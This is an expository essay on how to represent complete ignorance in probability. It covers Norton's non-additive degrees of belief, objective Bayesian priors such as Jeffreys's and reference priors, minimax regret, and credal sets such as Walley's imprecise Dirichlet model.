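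The formula for u reverses the order of the values and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. The formula for v also reverses the order but turns 0.5 into about 0.134, so x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Then x must be as likely to be above 0.5 as above 0.134, which leaves no probability between those two values. The same argument with other starting values leaves no probability in any other interval, so no probability distribution can meet both requirements.

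A completely ignorant system couldn't reject v on the grounds that nobody would ever measure anything by it. That may well be true, but it is a claim about which scales matter. Calling the question badly posed also doesn't help a classifier that has to produce an output anyway.

### Norton's alternative

Norton thinks most philosophers have drawn the wrong lesson from the contradictions. He regards the principle of indifference as close to a platitude, since it requires only that belief not differ without a reason. The contradictions come from combining it with *additivity*, the rule that the probability of "Ireland or Great Britain" is the sum of the two separate probabilities, so he keeps indifference and gives up additivity.

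*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) illustrates the problem with additivity here. Someone who thinks 20,000 different word counts for *The Tempest* are equally plausible has to give a probability of 1/20,000 to the claim that it has exactly 16,633 words. They might give a similar probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film. Yet learning that he wrote the screenplay would be astonishing, while learning that the play has 16,633 words would not. Additivity makes each word count look improbable because it divides a fixed total probability among many options.

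In Norton's system, degrees of belief needn't be numbers. He assumes only that we can compare them, and that a claim never gets a higher degree than anything it implies. A completely ignorant system gives each of the three countries the same degree, I. If it merges Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, it is still ignorant, so it must give France and the British Isles the same degree. "France" is the same claim as before and still has degree I, so the British Isles must also have degree I, just as Ireland and Great Britain each do separately. Repeated splitting and merging shows that every *contingent* claim, meaning one that logic alone doesn't settle, has degree I.

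Norton reaches the same result by a second route, through negation. If we know nothing about a claim, we know nothing about its denial either, and should give them the same degree. Suppose that A implies B. Then:

- A's degree is no higher than B's, because A implies B.
- The degree of not-B is no higher than that of not-A, because not-B implies not-A.
- Each denial has the same degree as the claim it denies, so B's degree is no higher than A's.

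A and B therefore have equal degrees. A slightly longer argument extends this result to claims that don't imply each other. The resulting state has three values: certainty for logical truths, complete disbelief for contradictions, and I for everything else. "The glass holds no more water than wine" and "the glass holds more water than wine" both get I whichever ratio we use, so changing the ratio no longer produces a contradiction.

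Norton concedes that this state is hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating. In his later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, he thinks that the facts of each domain determine which logic applies there, and that in many domains they support ordinary probabilities, so he doesn't recommend the state for all purposes. He uses I for physical systems whose laws allow several outcomes but assign no chances to them.

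### Objections to a single degree of ignorance

Eva argues in *Principles of Indifference* that Norton's state leads to foolish choices. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose sides are at most 2 feet long, so the area of a face is at most 4 square feet. You hold a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 if the area is between 1 and 2 square feet, and you can pay to exchange it for one that pays the same prize if the area is between 1 and 4. On Norton's account, both claims about the area have degree I. Eva assumes that people who are equally confident of two claims shouldn't pay anything to exchange a bet on one for an equal bet on the other. It follows that you shouldn't pay even a cent for the wider range.

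Norton hasn't answered this case in the works discussed here, but *The Material Theory of Induction* answers a related objection about bets. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and a system gives each the same degree as its denial. Even-money bets on all three will then look fair, but anyone who accepts them all wins one, loses two and ends up worse off. Norton responds that a system in this state should decline such bets. He could similarly say that the degree I doesn't determine what a bet is worth. The wider ticket would still be better, since it pays whenever the narrower one does, but something other than degrees of belief would have to set its price.

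Eva's own solution is not to compare options about which we have no evidence. "Between 1 and 2" and "between 2 and 3" are incomparable, but one can still be more confident of "between 1 and 4" than of either. Under a mild extra condition on how claims relate to their denials, Eva proves that only one such state is possible. In it, the system is more confident of one claim than of another only when logic requires it. This is close to Halpern and Koller's conclusion and has the same drawback. For example, the system would not compare the chances of drawing black from Wilcox's two urns, because drawing black from one doesn't imply drawing black from the other.

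Benétreau-Dupin accepts Norton's complaint about single distributions but thinks a credal set can avoid the problem. He compares such a set to a committee. Each member has an ordinary probability distribution, and the committee's opinions are whatever all the members agree on. If every possible distribution is represented, the members agree on nothing about any contingent claim, its parts or its denial. According to Benétreau-Dupin, this set meets all of Norton's criteria for ignorance.

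Norton disagrees about negation. Suppose a distribution in the set gives each of three countries a probability of 1/3. If the probability of each claim is swapped with that of its denial, each country gets 2/3. These add up to 2, so the result isn't a probability distribution and can't belong to the set. Benétreau-Dupin replies that this asks too much, and that it is enough to take one claim at a time and require that, for every distribution in the set, another gives the claim the same probability as the first gives its denial.

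Norton also objects that ignorance means holding none of the possible beliefs, whereas a system represented by the set seems to hold all of them at once. Benétreau-Dupin answers that the system has only one state of belief, which consists of what the set's members have in common. The two positions are now quite close on complete ignorance. *The Material Theory of Induction* accepts that giving every contingent claim a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, as the statistician Peter Walley proposed, is equivalent to giving it degree I.

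Benétreau-Dupin prefers sets mainly because their members can update on evidence, while it is unclear how the value I could ever change. He admits that the set of all distributions is no better, because no realistic amount of evidence would move some of its members. He therefore considers smaller sets, such as one with three members, each of which gives 90% to a different option and 5% to each of the other two.

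This set can learn, but every member gives "option 1 or option 2" a higher probability than option 1 alone, which is the additivity that Norton wanted to avoid. Benétreau-Dupin points out that a cautious decision rule can hide this additivity. The rule ranks one claim above another only if the lowest probability of the first is above the highest probability of the second. Here the lowest probability of "option 1 or option 2" is 10% and the highest probability of option 1 is 90%, so the rule ranks neither above the other. It therefore gives no reason to pay for a ticket on both options instead of one on option 1 alone, even though every member makes the ticket on both at least 5 percentage points more likely to win. Eva's objection to Norton applies to this rule too.

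## Priors derived by a formal rule

Many statisticians want to use a single prior without choosing a scale or a list of options by hand. Objective Bayes provides formal rules for this, so two people who apply the same rule to the same problem get the same answer. Ideally, they would also get the same answer if they described the problem differently. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, reviewed the many proposed rules and found that quite different arguments lead to Harold Jeffreys's priors or variants of them.

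### Ignorance of the scale

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) recommends "indifference between problems" instead of between events, and shows how his requirement of consistency can determine a prior.

In one of Jaynes's examples, two observers time the same series of random events with clocks that run at different speeds. Neither knows anything about t, the average time between events. (Jaynes uses the rate of events, which leads to a prior of the same form.) Suppose the second clock runs q times as fast as the first, so an average of t on the first clock is qt on the second.

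1. The observers are describing the same process, so they must agree on the probability of any particular range. If their densities are f and g, this requires f(t) = q g(qt).
2. They know equally little about the time scale, so they should use the same density, which makes g equal to f.
3. Hence f(t) = q f(qt) for every q. Setting t to 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q.

The prior for t is therefore proportional to 1/t. It makes an average between 1 and 10 seconds as probable as one between 10 and 100 seconds. In the wine and water problem, this density had the same form for both ratios.

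Unlike the ratio in the earlier example, t has no limits. Each tenfold range of t gets the same weight, and there are infinitely many such ranges, so the total weight is infinite and can't be rescaled to one. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*. Jaynes regards it as an idealisation, since no real problem would look the same at the size of an atom and at the size of a galaxy.

The same method gives a prior for a coin's unknown chance of heads, α. Jaynes imagines a large population whose members disagree about α because they have read different newspapers. Everyone then hears the same new piece of evidence and updates by Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each person's odds, α/(1 − α), by the same factor. Jaynes calls the population completely ignorant if the overall spread of opinion is the same afterwards as before. The odds must then have a density proportional to 1/odds, just as t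 had, and converting from odds to α gives

$$f(\alpha) \propto \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

This density is also improper, and its weight is concentrated near 0 and 1. Jaynes thinks this concentration is sometimes right. If one small sample from an unlabelled jar dissolves in water, a chemist will conclude that the rest would too, but a uniform prior gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample dissolves. Jaynes accepts the uniform prior when we already know that both results are possible, and points out that updating his own prior on one success and one failure gives the uniform prior.

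A claim of complete ignorance isn't enough to fix the prior, as Jaynes himself says. Someone also has to specify which changes leave the problem the same, and Norton's proof about x, u and v showed that changes that each look harmless can place incompatible requirements on the prior.

### Jeffreys's rule

In 1946 Jeffreys published a rule that doesn't require finding such changes. It starts from the possible observations and uses *Fisher information*, which measures how well one observation distinguishes a value of the unknown from nearby values. A coin with a 1% chance of heads is fairly easy to tell from one with a 2% chance, because the second lands heads twice as often. Telling 50% from 51% takes far more tosses.

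To calculate the Fisher information, take the logarithm of the probability of each result, find how steeply it changes with the unknown, and average the squared slopes. For a coin, heads has log-probability ln α, with slope 1/α, and tails has ln(1 − α), with slope −1/(1 − α). The average is

$$I(\alpha) = \alpha\,\frac{1}{\alpha^2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2} = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

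Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of this:

$$f(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

Jeffreys's prior favours values of α near 0 and 1 less than Jaynes's prior does, and it integrates to one. It gives a probability of about 20% that α is below 10%, compared with 10% under a uniform prior. When there are several unknowns, the Fisher information is a matrix, and the prior is proportional to the square root of its determinant, which reflects how well an observation separates nearby values of all the unknowns together.

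The square root is the reason that the rule survives rescaling. Suppose someone describes the coin by another quantity φ instead of α. The chain rule multiplies every slope by dα/dφ. The information therefore changes by the square of this factor, and its root by the factor itself:

$$\sqrt{I(\varphi)} = \sqrt{I(\alpha)}\,\left|\frac{d\alpha}{d\varphi}\right|$$

A probability density changes by the same factor when its scale changes, because the probability of any interval must stay the same. A statistician therefore gets the same prior for φ by applying the rule to α and converting the result as by applying the rule to φ directly.

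Jeffreys's prior for a coin with probability α of heads is flat in φ, where α = sin²φ. The Fisher information per toss is 4 for every φ, so equal steps in φ are equally easy to detect. Jeffreys's rule therefore assigns equal probabilities to equal intervals on the scale where the experiment has the same resolution everywhere.

The rule therefore gives no prior for the glass of wine and water until someone specifies a measurement. If we measure by drawing a tiny drop that is either pure wine or pure water, the share of wine corresponds to α. The probability that the glass holds at least as much wine as water is then 1/2, whichever ratio we started with.

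### Priors that leave the most to learn

The statistician José Bernardo proposed a different starting point in 1979. Someone with a sharp prior expects to learn little from data, so an ignorant system should have the prior under which it expects to learn the most. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, made this rigorous. For a prior q over an unknown θ and possible data x, the expected amount of learning is

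$$\iint p(x\mid\theta)\,q(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{q(\theta)}\,dx\,d\theta$$

The logarithm compares the probability of θ after the data with its probability before, and the integral averages this over everything that might happen.

Maximising the average information gained from a fixed amount of data can give strange results. The prior that makes a single toss most informative puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails, since one toss then reveals which coin it is. Ghosh (2011) notes in *Objective Priors* that such maximisation can in general lead to a prior concentrated on finitely many values. Bernardo's method therefore uses the limit in which the whole experiment is repeated indefinitely. *Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011) defends this on principle, on the grounds that only unlimited data would supply all the information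 the system lacks.

The result is called a *reference prior*. With one unknown and a well-behaved model, it is Jeffreys's prior, which also maximises a family of other measures of information. Van Biesbroeck (2023), in *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence*, describes reference prior theory as one of the most studied ways to design noninformative priors. With several unknowns, a reference prior can differ from Jeffreys's because the method treats the unknowns in order of interest.

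### Worst-case regret

Data compression provides an argument for Jeffreys's prior that doesn't depend on any idea of ignorance. Jääsaari explains in *Minimax Optimal Bayes Mixtures for Memoryless Sources* (2017) that a sequence with probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. A forecaster with a low total log loss is therefore also a good compressor.

Suppose a forecaster has to predict ten tosses and wants the smallest worst-case loss. The earlier argument about minimising the worst loss also applies to whole sequences, so the forecaster should give each of the 1,024 sequences the same probability. It then predicts 50% on every toss, whatever the earlier tosses were, and always loses 10 ln 2 in total, about 6.93. If all ten tosses land heads, that is a poor result, because someone who had predicted heads with certainty would have lost nothing.

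*Regret* measures this shortfall. It is the forecaster's loss minus the loss of the best fixed chance, chosen in hindsight. Here is the regret of three forecasters over ten tosses:

| Forecaster | 5 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 6.93 |
| Uniform prior over α | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| Jeffreys's prior over α | 1.40 | 1.74 |

No forecaster can guarantee a regret below about 1.54. The forecaster that achieves this minimum gives each sequence a probability proportional to what the best fixed chance would have given it. According to Jääsaari, its toss-by-toss predictions take exponential time to compute, so in practice people look for priors that come close to the minimum.

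The general formula that Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, give for long sequences implies that the best possible worst case for a coin is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\pi n}{2}$$

After 1,000 tosses, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is only 3.7, while a forecaster that always predicts 50% can reach 693. Jeffreys's prior achieves the optimum in the long run if the share of heads stays away from 0 and 1. If every toss lands heads, its regret remains about 0.35 too high, so an optimal prior needs slightly more weight near 0 and 1. Hedayati and Bartlett (2012), in *The Optimality of Jeffreys Prior for Online Density Estimation*, add that, in regular models, a Bayesian forecaster predicts optimally only if it uses Jeffreys's prior.

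Minimising worst-case loss leads to equal probabilities for all sequences of tosses, and minimising worst-case regret leads to Jeffreys's prior or something near it. Regret seems the more sensible target for a system meant to learn, but someone has to choose the rival forecasters it is measured against. If the rivals all give heads the same chance on every toss, they can't exploit the order of the tosses, so a system that competes only with them may do badly against a forecaster that detects heads and tails alternating.

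### The prediction formula

With K options instead of two, most of the usual proposals lead to one formula. If option i has occurred n_i times in n observations, the probability that it occurs next is

$$\frac{n_i + a}{n + Ka}$$

The number a works like an imaginary count for each option before the data arrive. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, lists the classic values: 0 (J. B. S. Haldane), 1/K (Wilfred Perks), 1/2 (Jeffreys) and 1 (Laplace). Haldane's prior for a coin is the one Jaynes derived.

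Before any observations, every positive a gives each option probability 1/K, but with a = 0 the formula is 0/0, which is undefined. So three of the four priors start with the same predictive distribution and differ only in how much evidence it takes to change it.

The difference can be enormous, as Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, show with a table of 1,000 cells. There are only three observations, two in cell 240 and one in cell 876. Jeffreys's prior adds 1/2 to every cell, which makes the total 3 + 500 = 503. The probability that the next observation falls in one of the two observed cells is

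$$\frac{2.5 + 1.5}{503} \approx 0.8\%$$

The 998 empty cells share the other 99.2%. If a is 1/1000 instead, the imaginary counts add up to only 1, and the two observed cells get about 75%:

| Prior | a | Option seen once, K = 4, n = 1 | Two observed cells, K = 1,000, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Perks | 1/K | 62.5% | 75% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 50% | 0.8% |
| Laplace | 1 | 40% | 0.5% |

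Berger and colleagues recommend a value of roughly 1/K here. They object that Jeffreys's prior contains far more information than the data, and say they know of no problem with several unknowns for which they would recommend Jeffreys's prior.

The example also shows that a prior can be unaffected by a change of scale and still depend on how the options are described. Merging the 998 empty cells into a single cell called "other" reduces K to 3, and Jeffreys's prior then gives the two observed cells a combined probability of 4/4.5, or 89%, instead of 0.8%. Perks's value moves from 75% to 92%. Only Haldane's prior is unaffected, because it adds nothing to any cell. But it is badly overconfident, and Bernard calls it "too data-glued". After one observation, it gives the observed option a probability of 100%.

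*Minimax Optimal Bayes Mixtures for Memoryless Sources over Large Alphabets* (2018) proves that a different value, a = 1/3, has the smallest worst-case regret within this family of priors when K is large compared with n. For three observations, any K above 13 is large enough. With 1,000 cells, a = 1/3 gives the two observed cells a combined probability of only 1.1%.

With a = 1/3, the regret is about 17.4 whether the three observations fall in the same cell or in three different ones. With a = 1/1000, it is 8.0 if they share a cell and 19.2 if they all differ. The smaller value of a reduces regret a lot when observations repeat and increases it slightly when they don't. It is the better choice for anyone who expects repetition, but that expectation is an opinion about the world.

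Datta and Liseo (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, think it "hopeless" to look for a good automatic prior when there are three observations and about 1,000 unknowns. An alternative is to let the data influence *a*. Berger and colleagues consider putting a prior on *a*. A simpler method is to choose the value of *a* that makes the three observations most probable. That value is about 0.0014, and it gives the observed cells 68% of the probability. Hutter (2013) derives a total prior weight that adapts to the data, and notes that short sequences over large sets of options are common in machine learning, including language processing.

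### Dependence on the question and the experiment

Reference priors do well in the 1,000-cell problem for questions about a single cell. The method adds 1/2 to that cell's count and 1/2 to the count of everything else. Cell 240, which has two of the three observations, then gets 2.5/4, or 62.5%. Cell 876 gets 37.5%, and an empty cell gets 12.5%. But each answer comes from a different prior, and they can't all belong to a single distribution because, with 998 empty cells, they add up to more than 12,000%.

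Sivaganesan (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, calls the reference approach the best formal method available, but finds it inconvenient that users may have to switch priors to estimate a different unknown. Using one prior for every unknown can be worse. Berger and colleagues give an example with many separate quantities, each measured once with an error variance of 1. Jeffreys's prior is flat for each quantity and gives sensible estimates of all of them. But as the number of quantities grows, the estimate it gives for the average of their squares settles at 2 above the true value, and the posterior narrows around that wrong answer.

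The priors also depend on how the experimenter plans to collect the data. Suppose that, instead of tossing a coin a fixed number of times, someone tosses it until it has landed heads three times. On average this takes 3/α tosses, so the Fisher information has an extra factor of 1/α, and Jeffreys's prior becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{1-\alpha}}$$

Suppose an experimenter plans to toss a coin until the third head, which arrives on the tenth toss. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 28.6%. If the experimenter had instead planned ten tosses and seen the same sequence, it would be 31.8%. Bernard counts this as a violation of the likelihood principle, under which the data should matter only through their probability under each possible value of α. It is also hard to see why ignorance about a coin should depend on when the experimenter plans to stop tossing it.

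### Improper priors

With an improper prior, Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee a sensible result. Sometimes the posterior is improper too, and software may not reveal this. In *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), a published dialogue, Bernardo mentions users who obtained "nice pictures of posterior distributions that do not exist". A very wide proper prior doesn't solve the problem. Berger and colleagues consider it more dangerous, because the answer then depends on the chosen width and nothing in the computation warns the user.

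An improper prior can give a misleading posterior even when that posterior is proper. Berger, Bernardo and Sun's 2009 paper discusses a case where θ is an unknown positive whole number, and x is equally likely to be half of θ (rounded down), twice θ, or twice θ plus one. If x is 10, θ must be 5, 20 or 21. A flat prior gives each of these a probability of 1/3, so "20 or 21" gets 2/3. Yet for any θ above 1, the guess "2x or 2x + 1" is right only a third of the time, when x is half of θ. The paper requires an improper prior to approximate proper priors on wider and wider ranges well, on average over the data. The flat prior fails this requirement here. A prior proportional to 1/θ meets it and gives "20 or 21" a probability of about 33%.

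*Marginalisation paradoxes* arise when two ways of calculating the same posterior disagree. Suppose measurements follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and two analysts want to know only the ratio μ/σ. The first uses all the data with the standard prior, proportional to 1/σ, and gets a posterior for the ratio that depends on the data only through a single summary. The second notices that the distribution of this summary depends only on the ratio, so works from the summary alone. In 1972 Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid proved that the second analyst can't reproduce the first one's answer.

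Bernardo concluded from such cases that no single prior can be right for every question about a model, which influenced his work on reference priors. Wallstrom argues in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors* that the second analyst's method isn't valid when the prior is improper, so there was no reason to expect the answers to match. If that is right, the mismatch doesn't show that improper priors are inconsistent, but the argument doesn't address the failure with whole numbers.

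### Priors as conventions

Defenders of these priors often deny that the priors describe ignorance. Bernardo tells Irony and Singpurwalla that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge". He regards probability as personal belief, and says that he wouldn't always be prepared to bet according to a reference posterior. Its purpose is to show what someone could conclude if the data dominated the answer. On this view, the prior's dependence on the experiment is not a flaw, because how far the data can dominate depends on what data will be collected.

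Jeffreys had moved in a similar direction. In his 1931 book, quoted by Kass and Wasserman, he wrote that anyone who assigns a different probability on the same data "is simply wrong". By the 1950s he thought that several methods might be equally good and that scientists could choose between them by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. He answered "but who needs a definition?" when the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had defined "know nothing".

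Defending a formal rule as a convention is reasonable when data are plentiful. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, Haldane's prior gives a probability of 30% for heads on the next toss and Laplace's gives 30.04%, so the choice between them matters little. Kass and Wasserman accept Jeffreys's rules in such cases but warn against trusting any default when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. Those are the cases where a learning system needs a baseline of ignorance, because the data can't yet correct it. A shared convention would make the answers of different systems comparable, but it gives no reason to prefer 75% to 0.8% for the two observed cells.

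## Sets of probabilities in place of a single one

For the two observed cells, a system could report the whole range from 0.8% to 75%. Several philosophers and statisticians think ignorance calls for this kind of answer. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book set out the statistical theory, wrote that "there are limits to the power of reason" when information is scarce (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). Elga rejects this view in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but quotes two philosophers who hold it. Isaac Levi thought that on some evidence a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", and James M. Joyce described imprecise degrees of belief as "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

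### Weight and balance

Joyce's argument uses a distinction that Keynes drew in 1921. The *balance* of evidence is how far it favours one answer over another, and its *weight* is how much relevant evidence there is. Keynes wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but "something seems to have increased in either case".

Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second has never been tossed. The evidence favors neither heads nor tails for either coin, so it is balanced for both, but only the first coin's evidence has any weight, meaning amount. Joyce wants the state of belief to reflect both balance and weight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the proposal, a coin known to be fair gets the set {0.5}, and a coin of unknown bias gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.

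Defenders of single distributions reply that weight shows in how strongly a belief resists change from new evidence, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls *resilience*. With a flat prior over each coin's chance of heads, the probability of heads after 50 heads in 100 tosses is 51/102, and another head raises it only to 52/103, or 50.5%. For the coin that nobody has tossed, the first head raises it from 1/2 to 2/3. So a single distribution over the chances does represent the difference in weight between the two coins.

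This is correct, but the Encyclopedia answers that it can't justify preferring a bet on the fair coin, because the expected value of a bet on the next toss depends only on the 50% probability. A rule that valued bets more highly when the probability is resilient would depart from standard Bayesian theory as much as sets of probabilities do. The Encyclopedia's answer will persuade only people who already think the preference is reasonable.

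The reply has another weakness. When the system is ignorant, the resilience of its probability depends on the prior. After one head, the probability of another would be 75% with Jeffreys's prior and 100% with Haldane's. A single distribution can show that evidence is scarce, but only by also assigning exact probabilities to claims about the coin's bias, for which the system has no more evidence than it has for heads.

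The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided, and a small bonus can reveal the difference. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays £100 if the fair coin lands heads, and someone offers to exchange it for the same ticket on the unknown coin. An extra penny should persuade you to accept if you are indifferent, but it might not if you are undecided. A system that gives both coins a 50% chance of heads has to be indifferent. A system that uses Joyce's sets values the second ticket at anything from £0 to £100, so an extra penny doesn't determine whether it should accept the exchange.

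People can also give a range because they have an exact degree of belief but find it hard to state. Levi set such cases aside, since only a range that the evidence itself calls for is a rival account of ignorance. Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence never calls for a range, because it always supports an exact probability, and that people may use ranges only because their reasoning is limited. The Encyclopedia replies that her argument shows only that some ranges come from limited reasoning.

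### Lower and upper probabilities

A credal set 𝒫 contains probability distributions p. For any claim X, the lower probability is the smallest value that a member of the set gives to X, and the upper probability is the largest:

$$\underline{P}(X) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(X), \qquad \overline{P}(X) = \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(X)$$

The upper probability of X is 1 minus the lower probability of not-X. For example, if every member of the set assigns rain a probability of at least 20%, then every member assigns dry weather at most 80%. When evidence arrives, the system updates every member by Bayes' theorem and collects the results into a new set.

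Credal sets can arise even when every judgement behind them is exact. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain in Paris and a 70% chance of rain in Lyon, but has no idea how the weather in the two cities is related. The probability of rain in both can't exceed 60%. It also can't be below 30%, because the two probabilities add up to 130% and so must overlap by at least 30%. Multiplying them gives 42%, but that assumes that rain in one city is independent of rain in the other.

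The bounds leave out some of the information in the set. For two tosses of the unknown coin, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 on each toss. Every member of the set also gives heads the same probability on both tosses, but the two ranges don't show this. For the same reason, averaging the members can lose information or even add some. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both think the events are independent. Their average gives each event 1/2, but it gives both together 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence would require. The average therefore treats the events as related, which neither forecaster believes.

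The philosopher Franz Huber proposed a measure of how far the evidence is silent about X:

$$1 - \underline{P}(X) - \underline{P}(\text{not-}X)$$

A credal set gives each event a range of probabilities, whose width is the upper probability minus the lower. For a single distribution the width is always zero, even when there is no evidence about the event. Walley tentatively suggested reading the width as a measure of weight, with a narrower range meaning more evidence. But the range may also be wide when there is plenty of evidence that conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses testify, one that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. In some cases new evidence even widens the range, which statisticians call dilation.

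Redescribing the possibilities doesn't change the *vacuous* set, which contains every distribution, but a system that starts with this set can't learn from data. Walley found this unsurprising for such a trivial model. For practical problems he recommended *near-ignorance* sets, which are vacuous about the next observation but restricted enough for the system to learn.

### The bag of marbles

Walley (1996) illustrated near-ignorance with a closed bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws marbles from it and wants the probability that the next one is red. Nobody knows what the bag contains, or even which colours are possible, so there is no obvious list of colours over which to spread probability. Walley concluded that the probability of red shouldn't depend on which list they use.

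The formula in the previous section added an imaginary count of *a* for every option. Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* fixes only the total of the imaginary counts, s, and allows every way of dividing it among the colours. Each division corresponds to one prior, and the credal set contains all of them. If colour i has come up n_i times in n draws, a prior that assigns it a share t_i of the imaginary counts gives it a probability of

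$$\frac{n_i + s\,t_i}{n + s}$$

This is lowest when the colour gets almost none of the imaginary counts and highest when it gets almost all of them, so the bounds are

$$\underline{P} = \frac{n_i}{n+s}, \qquad \overline{P} = \frac{n_i+s}{n+s}$$

Before the first draw, these are 0 and 1 for every colour. After n draws, the width is s/(n + s).

In Walley's example, the first six marbles are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the probability that the next one is red ranges from 1/8 to 3/8. Lee, who reproduces Walley's calculations in statistical software, also shows how the results from single priors change with the list of colours. The table below shows the results of the same formulas for four lists. In the last list, two of the three entries are for red.

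| List of colours | Perks | Jeffreys | Laplace | Walley, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, not red | 21.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 12.5–37.5% |
| Red, blue, green | 19.0% | 20.0% | 22.2% | 12.5–37.5% |
| Ten colours | 15.7% | 13.6% | 12.5% | 12.5–37.5% |
| Light red, dark red, not red | 23.8% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 12.5–37.5% |

Laplace's rule adds one imaginary marble for each entry on the list, so a longer list makes a smaller share of them red unless red has been split. In Walley's model, the total number of imaginary marbles stays at 2. Merging blue and green adds their counts and shares, and red's share of the imaginary marbles can still be anywhere from none to all of them. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur studied the general class of predictions that don't depend on the list of options, which includes Walley's.

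The width of the model's range also reflects the amount of evidence. Suppose a bag has produced 100 red marbles in 200 draws, and the possible outcomes are listed as "red" and "not red". Bernard points out that the usual single priors give red a probability of 50%, the same as before any draws. With s = 2, Walley's range has narrowed from 0–100% to 49.5–50.5%.

Lee uses the same credal set to bound probabilities about the whole bag. After the original six draws, the probability that at least half the marbles are red lies between 0.8% and 22.7%.

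### Rinard's proof

Rinard (2014), in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, proved that starting with a range narrower than 0 to 1 brings back the paradoxes of redescription. They return even with a range such as 20% to 80%, which may seem less extreme than 0 to 1 and would still express a lot of uncertainty.

Joyce and the philosopher Brian Weatherson had suggested that credal sets solve those paradoxes, because options that deserve equal treatment can have equal ranges instead of equal probabilities. Rinard tests this with the factory that makes cubes with sides of at most 2 feet. We have no reason to favour a length of 0 to 1 foot over one of 1 to 2 feet. We also have no reason to favour any of the four face areas 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 square feet. A length of 0 to 1 foot is the same claim as an area of 0 to 1 square foot, so all these claims should have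 the same range, from c to d.

1. One of the two lengths must be right. If a member of the set gives the shorter length probability d, it gives the longer one 1 − d, which can't be below c. If a member gives the shorter length c, it gives the longer one 1 − c, which can't be above d. Together these require d = 1 − c.
2. Some member gives the smallest area probability d. That leaves 1 − d, which is c, for the other three areas together. But each of them must get at least c, so together they need at least 3c. This is possible only if c is 0, and then d is 1.

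With a range of 20% to 80%, for instance, some member of the set gives the smallest area a probability of 80%. That leaves 20% for the other three areas combined, although each is supposed to get at least 20%. Rinard shows that the same problem arises if the range excludes its end points.

The full range from 0 to 1 avoids the contradiction, and Joyce and Weatherson at first recommended it. Rinard thinks no range should reach 0 or 1, partly because a range that does can make learning impossible. Rinard concludes that the cube factory problem is as hard for credal sets as for single distributions, and gives no reason to prefer either.

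Walley's model weakens that conclusion, because it can allow learning from a range that starts at 0 to 1. The model gives all the lengths and areas that range before anyone has measured a cube. If the first cube has a side of less than 1 foot, the range for "less than 1 foot" becomes 1/3 to 1 with s = 2, and so does the range for "less than 1 square foot". Rinard has other objections to such ranges, but the paradoxes seem to favour credal sets if near-ignorance is acceptable. However, the updated ranges depend on s, and neither the cubes nor the marbles determine what s should be.

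### Who chooses s

The value of s is the number of observations it takes to halve the initial width of the range. If s is close to 0, the model behaves like Haldane's prior and gives red a probability of about 1/6 after the six draws, whichever list is used. As s grows without limit, the set approaches the vacuous one. Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2 and gives two arguments that it should be at least 1.

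The first argument concerns the list of options. Perks's rule divides a total imaginary count of 1 equally among the entries. Splitting or merging colours could make red's share of that count almost anything from 0 to 1, so the answer after six draws could be anywhere from 1/7 to 2/7, which is exactly Walley's range for s = 1. The same argument applied to Laplace's rule gives a range from 0 to 1, because the total grows with every new entry. So the argument supports s = 1 only for someone who already prefers Perks's rule to Laplace's.

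Bernard's other argument uses standard statistical tests. Suppose a treatment succeeds in eight cases out of ten, and we ask whether its true success rate is above one half. A classical test calculates how often results this good or better would occur if the rate were exactly one half. The answer depends on when the experimenter planned to stop, and on whether "or better" includes the observed result itself. Bernard finds values from 11/1024 to 56/1024, or about 1.1% to 5.5%. Under the usual single priors, the probability that the rate is at most one half falls within the same range, and Walley's model with s = 1 has exactly these bounds. One model therefore covers the answers of two rival schools of statistics, but this agreement does not show that it learns at the right speed.

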